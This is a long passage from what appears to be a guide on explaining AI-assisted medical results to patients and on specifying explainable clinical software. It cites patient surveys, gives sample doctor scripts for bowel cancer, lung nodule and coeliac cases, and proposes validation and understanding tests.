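Patients also differ in whether they want to hear about AI. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian hospital. Of these, 36 thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 23 wanted it used in their own. Another 23 were unsure, and 5 did not want it. In interviews, one patient said that AI was the doctor's tool and "he doesn't need to tell me". Another wanted to know because AI would have influenced the doctor's opinion. Some doctors thought that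 telling patients respected their autonomy, while others feared it would confuse them. A doctor can accommodate both kinds of patient by mentioning the software in a sentence and inviting questions.

Those questions may be about what the software left out. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback on a website that estimates the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. Apart from display faults, the most common theme was why the model left out a factor the user considered important. One woman with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chance must be lower than the estimate. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out of the model because it did not significantly predict live birth. The website did not mention this.

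A list of top factors could not have answered her question, because it covers only the features a model uses. The bowel cancer patient might similarly ask whether the software took her father's cancer into account. Her doctor therefore needs to know which common risk factors the model omits and, if possible, why.

Patients may also want to know more than they ask about. In a follow-up survey of 11 people with experience of fertility treatment, nobody asked about the model's reasoning in their own words, and only one mentioned accuracy. When Sivaprasad and colleagues offered a list of questions, six people chose the one about reasoning and eight chose questions about performance or data.

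### What patients understand

Whole numbers make risks easier to work out, but most people still find the calculation difficult. In Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 medical and psychology students read about a virus that infects 10 of every 1,000 people. A test detects 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 990. The students were asked how many of the people who test positive are infected. The answer is 8 out of 103, but only 36.2% got it right, and the most common mistake was to give the test's sensitivity, 8 out of 10. When the researchers gave the figures as odds, 21.6% were right.

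A doctor should therefore do this arithmetic before the appointment and give the patient only the result. For a single risk, the 2013 primer *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* accepts either a simple frequency or a simple percentage, as long as the doctor specifies the group it describes. For example, the doctor could say "20% of people with a result like yours have bowel cancer" instead of "Your chance is 20%", which leaves out the group.

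Some people prefer percentages. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 7 of 14 people interviewed found frequencies hard to understand, and one had trouble imagining 190 out of 1,000. A doctor can use groups of 100 where possible and also offer the percentage. She should not rely on words such as "rare" alone. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people gave higher and less accurate estimates of risk when they read only a verbal description than when they also saw a number.

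A patient can understand a number and still misjudge how serious it is. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that patients often see a high fracture risk, such as 20% or more, as low or intermediate. The woman with the 20% bowel cancer risk may do the same unless her doctor adds that the average person in the records has a risk of about 1%.

Some patients have difficulty understanding even well-presented numbers. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared several well-designed ways of showing survival rates and side effects for breast cancer treatment, and found that women understood them about equally well. But in every format, women with low health literacy, meaning difficulty in understanding and using health information, understood the survival rates less well. Yet with one display of side effects, these women felt better informed than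 the others did. Asking a patient whether she understands is therefore an unreliable way to check.

Lay people can sometimes use an AI explanation to correct a mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports a 2019 experiment with 4,302 online workers. Each worker judged whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI suggestion, and others saw both the suggestion and the words behind it, such as "normal" and "clear". For each sentence, the researchers took the majority answer of three people. The table covers only the sentences that people without AI got wrong.

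| AI suggestion | Correct without an explanation | Correct with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

Some explanations of wrong suggestions cited irrelevant words such as "left", which may have made readers suspicious. Explanations made no significant difference for sentences that people already understood. Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when the AI is confident, but they found a significant benefit only for the less confident suggestions.

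The readers could check the highlighted words against the sentence in front of them, but a patient has no comparable way to check a list of factors behind her cancer risk. The experiment tested whether people could classify a sentence, not whether they could understand their own illness or choose a treatment.

### An order for the conversation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published a worked example for hospitals, *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, in which a neural network detects possible cancer on an MRI scan. A clinician first tells the patient, face to face, the reasons for the result, its consequences, who is responsible and how well the system performs. A second layer of explanation, given on paper, by email or in an app, covers the data and the steps taken to make the system fair.

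The example includes showing the patient the areas the software highlighted, which the ICO calls intuitive. This may be too intuitive, because a patient could easily mistake a bright patch for proof of cancer. Leaving information about fairness to a leaflet is also risky. If nobody has tested the software on people like the patient, the doctor should tell her.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The patient learns in one sentence that AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible. She then gets a 30-second summary of the tool's purpose, its main limits and any groups for whom it may work less well, with a link to more detail. Finally, she explains in her own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, a technique called teach-back.

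This proposal prepares a patient for the use of AI, but it does not cover the result or the doctor's reasons. One of its sample sentences describes a system as 97% accurate overall but says it may be less reliable in people over 75. The warning about age is useful, but the patient can learn little from the accuracy figure, because if 1 in 100 people has a disease, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

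Neither publication reports a test with patients. Li and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure whether at least 80% of patients understand the explanation, but they have no results yet.

The following order combines parts of both and is also untested:

1. The doctor says what the software was for and that the advice is her own.
2. She gives the result as a number out of 100, with a comparison.
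3. She says how reliable that number is for people like the patient, or that nobody has checked.
4. She gives her own clinical reasons.
5. She says what is still unknown, including any important fact the software did not use.
6. She describes the options, with numbers for the main risks.
7. She asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words, and goes over anything that was unclear.

If the patient asks why the software gave its result, the doctor can add the model's explanation, provided that someone has tested whether it reflects how the model reached the result. She does not have to explain everything. Menon, Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (2024), argue from the history of informed consent that a targeted explanation can serve patients better than a complete one. They also point out that a doctor's account of her own reasoning can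 be partly a justification she constructs afterwards. If she writes down her view before she sees the software's reasons, she can later check her memory against the note.

### Three model explanations

All the patients and figures in these explanations are invented. The first explanation is for the 62-year-old woman with the 20% risk, assuming she has not had the hip operation.

| What the doctor says | What it rests on |
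|---|---|
| "The hospital uses a computer program to find people who might need a bowel examination, and it picked out your record. The advice I'm giving you is my own, though." | Background |
| "Of every 100 people with a result like yours, about 20 have bowel cancer and 80 don't. For an average person, it's about 1 in 100." | Validation evidence |
| "We checked this on 200 of our own patients, but there weren't enough women of your age to check them separately." | Validation evidence |
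| "What raised the program's estimate most, compared with an average person, was your low haemoglobin. That's the part of your blood that carries oxygen." | The model's own account |
| "I'd want to look into that anyway, because it can mean bleeding in the bowel. You've also lost weight without trying." | Clinical reasons |
| "I can't tell yet whether you have cancer. A colonoscopy is the best way to find out, but about 2 in every 1,000 people have serious bleeding or a tear. You could have a stool test first, though it can miss a cancer, or you could decide against both." | Clinical reasons |
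| "I've told you a lot. How would you explain to your family why I'm offering this test?" | Check of understanding |

If the hospital has not tested the list of factors, the doctor should leave out the sentence about what raised the estimate. The patient would lose little, because the low haemoglobin is also one of the clinical reasons.

In the second example, software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. The hospital has followed up 50 patients whose nodules had similar scores, and 30 had cancer. The radiologist therefore tells the patient that the chance of cancer is 60 in 100 rather than 87 in 100.

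| What the radiologist says | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "I read your scan with the help of a program that marks spots that could be cancer. It marked one in your right lung." | Background |
| "We've followed up 50 people here with similar scores, and 30 had cancer. That's 60 in 100, but 50 people isn't many, so the real figure could be nearer 50 or 70." | Validation evidence |
| "The coloured patch shows which area affected the score most. It doesn't show what it was about that area that mattered." | The model's own account |
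| "What worries me is that the spot has a ragged edge and has grown since last year." | Clinical reasons |
| "We need a tissue sample to be sure. When we take one with a needle, air leaks around the lung in about 20 of every 100 people, and it usually clears up by itself. You could have another scan in three months instead, but a cancer could grow in that time." | Clinical reasons |
| "Could you tell me what you see as the main difference between having the sample now and waiting?" | Check of understanding |

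In the third, a language model has suggested coeliac disease as another possible cause of the 62-year-old woman's symptoms.

| What the doctor says | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "I used a program that answers medical questions to see whether I'd missed anything. It suggested coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that damages the gut." | Background |
| "I can't tell you how often it's right about patients like you, because I haven't seen any figures." | Validation evidence is missing |
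| "It gave reasons, but they may not be how it got its answer, so I'm not relying on them." | The model's own account, which she sets aside |
| "I do know that coeliac disease can cause a low blood count and weight loss, and you have both. So can bowel cancer, which is why I still recommend the colonoscopy." | Clinical reasons |
| "A blood test can look for coeliac disease. Please keep eating bread and pasta until then, because the test can miss it in people who have given up gluten." | Clinical reasons |
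| "Just so I know I've been clear, what will you eat before the test?" | Check of understanding |

The radiologist could easily have given a misleading version of the second explanation:

> "The AI estimates an 87% chance that this is cancer. The red patch shows that it detected the ragged edge. I noticed the edge too, so its result agrees with my opinion, and you need a biopsy."

The first sentence presents the score as the patient's chance of cancer, although only 60% of patients with similar scores had it. The second attributes a reason to the software that nobody can read from a heat map. The radiologist had also seen the software's mark before forming a view, so the two opinions were not independent. Finally, "you need" hides the fact that the patient has a choice. A corrected version would be:

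> "About 60 of every 100 people here with a score like this had cancer. The red patch shows where the program's score mostly came from, but not why. I can see a ragged edge myself, though I'd already seen the program's mark when I looked. I recommend a biopsy, and I'd like to go through the other options with you."

### When the patient does not want AI

If a patient asks for a decision without AI, Li and colleagues would offer her a review by humans alone, without penalty. The doctor should first ask what worries her. In Koshmanova and colleagues' survey, the patients who were unsure about AI or unwilling to use it were most often highly concerned about losing human contact. A doctor can address that concern by taking time to talk, with or without the software. The objection may also have little to do with AI. Rossi and colleagues found that people who reported more discrimination in medical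 settings had less trust in recommendations in general.

If the patient still objects, the doctor should tell her what refusing would change. For example, a woman who refuses AI in mammography screening can still have the standard reading by two radiologists, but in the MASAI trial this found fewer cancers than screening with AI support.

A doctor cannot forget a score, so if the patient wants an opinion formed without it, a colleague who has not seen it can review her records and images. The 62-year-old woman's low haemoglobin and unexplained weight loss would justify offering a colonoscopy even without the flag. For a patient with no symptoms and normal blood counts, the flag might be the only reason to offer one, and without it the doctor would offer the usual screening for her age.

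### When the doctor disagrees with the software

Some of the doctors Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed worried that showing patients results that conflicted with the doctor's own judgement could cause needless anxiety, weaken trust in the doctor and lead to more tests. These concerns are a good reason not to list every harmless spot that the software marked and a radiologist confidently dismissed. They are a weaker reason to hide a disagreement about whether the patient should have a colonoscopy, since she might choose differently if she knew, and the law may require the doctor to tell her. Rossi and colleagues note that patients are also increasingly likely to see AI risk scores themselves, because they can read more of their own records. A patient who finds a 20% cancer risk there may wonder why nobody mentioned it.

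If the woman has had the hip operation, her doctor could say:

> "A computer program put your chance of bowel cancer at about 20 in 100. I think that's too high, because it used a blood test from just after your operation, when you'd lost a lot of blood. With your result from before the operation, it gives about 4 in 100. That doesn't rule out cancer, and I still can't explain your weight loss. I suggest a stool test now and another blood test in six weeks. If you'd rather have a colonoscopy straight away, we can talk about that."

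This explanation gives the patient a specific reason for the disagreement, and she can confirm it because she knows when she had the operation. A doctor who has only a general feeling that a result is wrong should tell the patient that she disagrees with the software's result but cannot yet say why, and offer another test or a colleague's opinion.

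## Specifying a system whose results can be explained

A doctor can explain a result only as well as the software allows. If the screen does not show the date of a blood count, or nobody stored the software version that calculated a risk, she cannot answer the patient's questions about either. A hospital buying software can require in the contract that such information be available, and a team building it can plan for this from the start.

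### Choosing the kind of model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her main reason is that a separate explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to the opaque model. If it were, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the opaque one. When explanations are right only 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell which ones are wrong.

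This applies best to explanations that approximate the model with a simpler one, as LIME does. A correctly calculated Shapley value can be accurate about what it measures. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much, and a list of each feature's share does leave out how the features combine.

She also has practical objections, which she illustrates with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this, so they cannot adjust for it sensibly. A doctor who does not know whether a cancer score already includes rectal bleeding has the same problem. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% if the form had five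 inputs.

Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they must be less accurate, a "myth", especially for records with meaningful features. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results let the team correct the data and significantly improve the predictions. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model but says she has not encountered one.

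Comparisons on patient records mostly support her. A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, cited in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026), reported no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tested logistic regression against TabPFN, a large pre-trained network for tables, on nine clinical classification tasks. The two models' AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other on eight tasks, with logistic regression slightly ahead on two. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, TabPFN scored 0.82 and logistic regression 0.69.

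Reviews of particular diseases are similarly mixed. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* evaluated models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit when doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). Machine learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and many came from small datasets. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, complex models did very well on their training data but worse than logistic regression in validation (0.76 against 0.80). *Risk prediction models for malnutrition in cancer patients* cites studies in which machine learning often performed better, by small margins.

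These reviews combine studies of different patients, so their averages are weak evidence about any one task. A team also can't easily predict which readable model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven readable classification methods, but no opaque models, on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking.

A hospital should also compare a readable model with what its staff use now. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), an opaque model predicted falls better than a readable score, but the readable score substantially improved on the existing tool.

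An opaque model may have complexity it does not need. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the main layers of eight large neural networks for tabular data with a simple linear step. The median loss in AUROC was at most 0.002. The shortened networks are still unreadable, so the finding does not show that a readable model would do as well.

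Explaining an opaque model can also be difficult in practice. For models that follow patients over time, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found that LIME and one common form of SHAP needed an impractical amount of computing, and that several other methods were too unreliable to trust.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each more complex one adds. The hospital should ask for that difference as a number of patients as well as in AUROC. Suppose two bowel cancer models each flag 575 of 10,000 people, and the readable one finds 80 of the 100 cancers while the opaque one finds 82. The hospital then has to weigh two more cancers found against the faults its staff could discover only in the readable model, such as the one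 Caruana's team found with asthma. If the opaque model found 95, the case for it would be much stronger.

Images need a different approach because a readable sum of pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image analysis much more accurate, but she thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Results from *iERM*, a system that grades scar tissue on the retina, support her view. The system first outlines the relevant structures, then grades the disease. It was more accurate than an ordinary network that went straight from scan to grade, both on the original data and on two outside datasets.

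### Inputs a doctor can recognise and correct

The specification should require every input to have a clinical name, a value, a unit, a date and a source, so that a doctor can check it. She can check a haemoglobin value against the laboratory report, for example, but not input number 417 of a compressed patient record.

Some useful inputs can never meet this standard. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) assessed XPRS, a tool that explains a patient's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and XPRS uses SHAP to give each gene and variant a share of the score. A doctor could tell her patient that the gene CDKAL1 raised the score, but she could not confirm this by examining the patient. The score also ignores diet and exercise. For such a tool, the laboratory has to check the inputs, and the doctor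 needs to know that it did.

Clinicians also want to check and correct the data a system uses. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four doctors and four nurses at a German hospital a mock-up of software that recommends ventilator settings. The nurses asked for a way to correct wrong input values by hand. The doctors wanted to see when staff had recorded each value and decide for themselves whether it was out of date.

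A doctor who dislikes a result could change the inputs until she gets a different one, so the software should keep the original value, show both results and record who made the change and why. For the 62-year-old woman with the recent hip operation, the screen would show 20% using her blood count from after surgery and 4% using the one from before it.

### Findings before a conclusion

In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues described an early two-stage system for retinal scans. One network drew a map of the tissues in the eye, and a second used the map to suggest how urgently the patient needed a specialist. If the map shows fluid where there is none, an eye doctor can see the mistake and distrust the suggestion, whereas a single network would show her only the suggestion.

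This design requires a lot of expert labour. For *Automatic Detection of Abnormalities and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy*, two experts separately marked abnormalities, pixel by pixel, on 300 retinal images. The design also works only for findings that experts can agree on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement was between 0.77 and 0.99 for six kinds of abnormality but 0.07 for abnormal new blood vessels, a sign of advanced disease. A doctor cannot reliably verify a finding that experts mark so differently, so the software should label it as uncertain or leave it to a specialist.

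A first stage can also discard useful information, such as a texture that nobody has named. The developers should measure this loss by comparing the system with a single-stage network trained on the same images.

Records data can be divided in the same way. The bowel cancer tool could first report that the woman's haemoglobin fell from 13.0 to 10.2 grams per decilitre in eight months and that she lost 5 kg, then give the 20% risk. These findings are also clinical reasons, so her doctor can use them even after rejecting the risk estimate.

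### Uncertainty and the option to give no answer

Bakumenko and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Some patients are hard to predict from the available information, however good the model is. In other cases, the model was trained on too few similar patients. They recommend that developers decide, before clinical use, when the software should withhold its answer, and test that it does so.

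A risk score of 20% already expresses the first kind of uncertainty. Expressing the second kind requires a range, such as the 9% to 31% from the bootstrapping example. A label such as "certainty: 85%" beside "risk: 20%" would probably confuse both doctors and patients.

For a diagnosis, developers can use conformal prediction, which produces a list of answers that the software cannot rule out. An invented example for the software that reads polyps works like this:

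1. The developers take 99 past polyps that were not in the training data and whose diagnosis is known.
2. For each one, they note the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. They find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 25%.
4. For a new polyp, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%.

If the network gives a new polyp a 90% chance of being cancerous and a 10% chance of being harmless, the list of possible diagnoses contains only cancer. If it gives 70% and 30%, both stay on the list and the software reports that it cannot tell. The list will include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of polyps on average, provided that new pictures resemble the 99 pictures. A new camera could make this guarantee fail. Because the 90% is an average over all polyps, the list could also miss the correct diagnosis more often for cancers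 than for harmless polyps.

The software has to check whether the patient resembles the training data. It can easily reject a 35-year-old if the training records start at age 50. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to detect, and the developers need to show how many their check misses. If an input is missing, Bakumenko and colleagues recommend a fixed fallback, such as a simpler model validated without that input.

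Withholding answers can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose software is right for 850 of 1,000 patients. If it withholds 100 answers, 60 of which would have been wrong, it is right for 810 of the remaining 900. Its reported accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, although it does no better for those 900 patients. If the other 100 are mostly people who rarely have blood tests, the tool also becomes less useful to that group. The supplier should report how often the tool gives no answer in each group, and the screen should make clear that "no estimate" does not mean low risk.

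### The first screen and the one below it

Before designing their mock-up, Jung and colleagues showed future users 17 kinds of explanation. The users chose two for the first screen: a warning about unusual inputs and the software's certainty. The second screen showed which inputs were available, how important each was, and simple rules that approximated the model.

Doctors and nurses both liked the first screen. The doctors found the second useful, but the nurses thought it contained too much. The doctors wanted "outlier warning" renamed "input warning", because an abnormal value in a very ill patient can be correct. They also advised removing the rules, because they feared the rules would make the model seem simpler than it was. Both groups could read the chart of important inputs, but one doctor asked "Which consequences should be drawn?", and the nurses doubted they would use it.

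Rahman and colleagues heard similar requests from 14 Australian intensive care staff. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional, and six wanted to see the level of certainty and any potential for bias. The staff preferred trends in measurements such as breathing rate to obvious facts such as a long hospital stay. Explanations mattered most to junior staff and to people new to a tool.

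Both studies asked for opinions, and neither tested whether a layout improved decisions. The doctors in the German study had also helped develop the software. The results are a reasonable starting point for a layout but not proof that it works.

For the bowel cancer tool, the first screen could show the risk out of 100, the average person's risk, the main findings with their dates, any warning about the inputs, and whether the patient belongs to a group for which there is little evidence. A second screen, one click away, could show all the inputs, how much each contributed to the result, the local validation results and the tool's version. Any warning that could change the decision should always be on the first screen.

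### Records that allow a result to be reconstructed

A patient may ask about a result a year later, after the model has been updated twice. The version record described earlier lets the hospital find the old number. To reconstruct what the doctor saw, the hospital also needs the explanation and its baseline, any warnings on the screen, corrections to the inputs and a working copy of the old model. Bakumenko and colleagues would add the patient's eventual diagnosis, so that staff can keep checking the model's accuracy.

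Such records contain sensitive data and cost money to keep, so the hospital has to limit access and set a retention period. If the supplier does not want to hand over old versions, it could keep them and agree to rerun any case on request.

### A one-page specification for the bowel cancer tool

A pass condition should include a target number and the data that will be used to test it. *Beyond the Model* gives a useful example from screening for diabetic eye disease. It uses separate data to choose thresholds that catch at least 95% of cases when safety comes first, or 90% when a service can accept slightly more missed cases, while keeping false alarms as low as possible.

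Requiring reasons that look right is less useful. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes a measure of whether the most important features match what clinical experts expect. A plausible list of features could pass without describing the model.

The figures below are proposals for the invented tool, and a real hospital would set its own.

| Requirement | Pass condition |
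|---|---|
| A readable model, unless an opaque one is clearly better | At the same number of flags, the best opaque model finds fewer than 3 extra cancers per 100 |
| Enough cancers found | On local records, the tool finds at least 80% of cancers and flags no more than 600 people per 10,000 |
| A calibrated risk | Of 200 local patients with predictions near 20%, between 30 and 50 had cancer |
| Results for patient groups | The supplier reports sensitivity and positive predictive value by age, sex and ethnicity, with the number of cancers behind each figure |
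| Recognisable inputs | The model uses no more than eight inputs, and all of them show a name, value, unit, date and source |
| Correctable inputs | In 50 trial corrections, the tool recalculates the risk and keeps both values every time |
| Accurate findings | Two nurses check 200 reported findings against patients' records and confirm at least 198 |
| A faithful explanation | In 1,000 records, the listed contributions add up to the displayed risk, to within 0.1 percentage points |
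| No answer without essential data | The tool withholds the risk in all of 100 test records with no haemoglobin value from the past year |
| No answer for unsuitable patients | The tool withholds the risk in at least 95 of 100 unsuitable test records and in no more than 5 of 100 suitable ones |
| Reconstruction | Staff rerun 200 old results and get the same risk, explanation and warnings every time |
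| Controlled updates | Before release, the hospital receives a list of every flag that changes in 10,000 test records |
| Understanding | Clinicians and lay listeners pass the acceptance test |

The line on faithfulness works because the model is additive. For an opaque model, the hospital would instead need tests that remove or mask the listed features. A readable model can still fail other lines. In *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, logistic regression detected depression in patients with lung disease about as well as more complex models, but its calibration worsened on later patients.

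An American developer could also use the evidence for several of these lines to address FDA's criterion 4.

### An acceptance test for understanding

Researchers often do not test their explanations with users. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined 274 papers on health care applications for their review. They excluded 84 for having no user study and another 39 for not evaluating the explanation.

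The following test would take place before the bowel cancer tool affects any patient:

1. The hospital recruits 20 clinicians who did not help to design the tool. Ten, chosen at random, see the full screen, and the other ten see only the risk.
2. Each clinician reviews 24 past cases. Eight contain a planted fault, such as a mistyped haemoglobin, a blood count from just after an operation, a patient outside the intended group, or a version of the model in which weight loss lowers the risk.
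3. In some cases, the clinician predicts how the result would change if one input were different, and then sees the answer.
4. In every case, the clinician decides whether to use the result or reject it, and names any fault.
5. The clinician has two minutes to explain one sound result to an adult with no medical training.
6. The listener answers questions without the clinician's help. How many people out of 100 with this result have cancer? Whose advice is it? Would iron tablets lower the risk of cancer? What is still unknown? What happens next?

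The organisers have to plant faults because a patient's outcome does not show whether her risk estimate was wrong. For example, most patients whose cancer risk is correctly estimated at 20% do not have cancer.

They should count missed faults and needless rejections separately, then combine them:

detection score = share of faulty results rejected − share of sound results rejected

A clinician who rejects 6 of the 8 faulty results and 2 of the 16 sound ones scores 75% − 12.5%, or 62.5 points. One who rejects everything scores zero. To pass, the group with the full screen might have to reject at least 70% of faulty results and no more than 15% of sound ones, and score at least 20 points more than the group that saw only the risk. At least 80% of the full-screen group's listeners should also answer each question correctly. The hospital can ask about satisfaction too, but those answers should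 not count towards a pass.

Most of the steps have published precedents. The third step measures "the capability of predicting a system's result", a definition of interpretability quoted by Bakumenko and colleagues. Jung and colleagues asked clinicians factual questions about each explanation, but each group answered together, so one well-informed member could have answered for the rest. The experiments on automation bias included wrong advice. The listener's questions extend the teach-back technique. The score, the thresholds and the combination of steps are proposals, and hospitals would need to test them before relying on them.

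The test is also small. If ten clinicians each see eight faults, they make 80 judgements in total. If they catch the fault in 56 of these, or 70%, the true rate could be from about 59% to 79%, and the range is wider because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Several hospitals could share the work and pool their results. If the clinicians keep missing the same fault, such as the blood count after an operation, the developers should change the screen and repeat the test with new clinicians and new cases.
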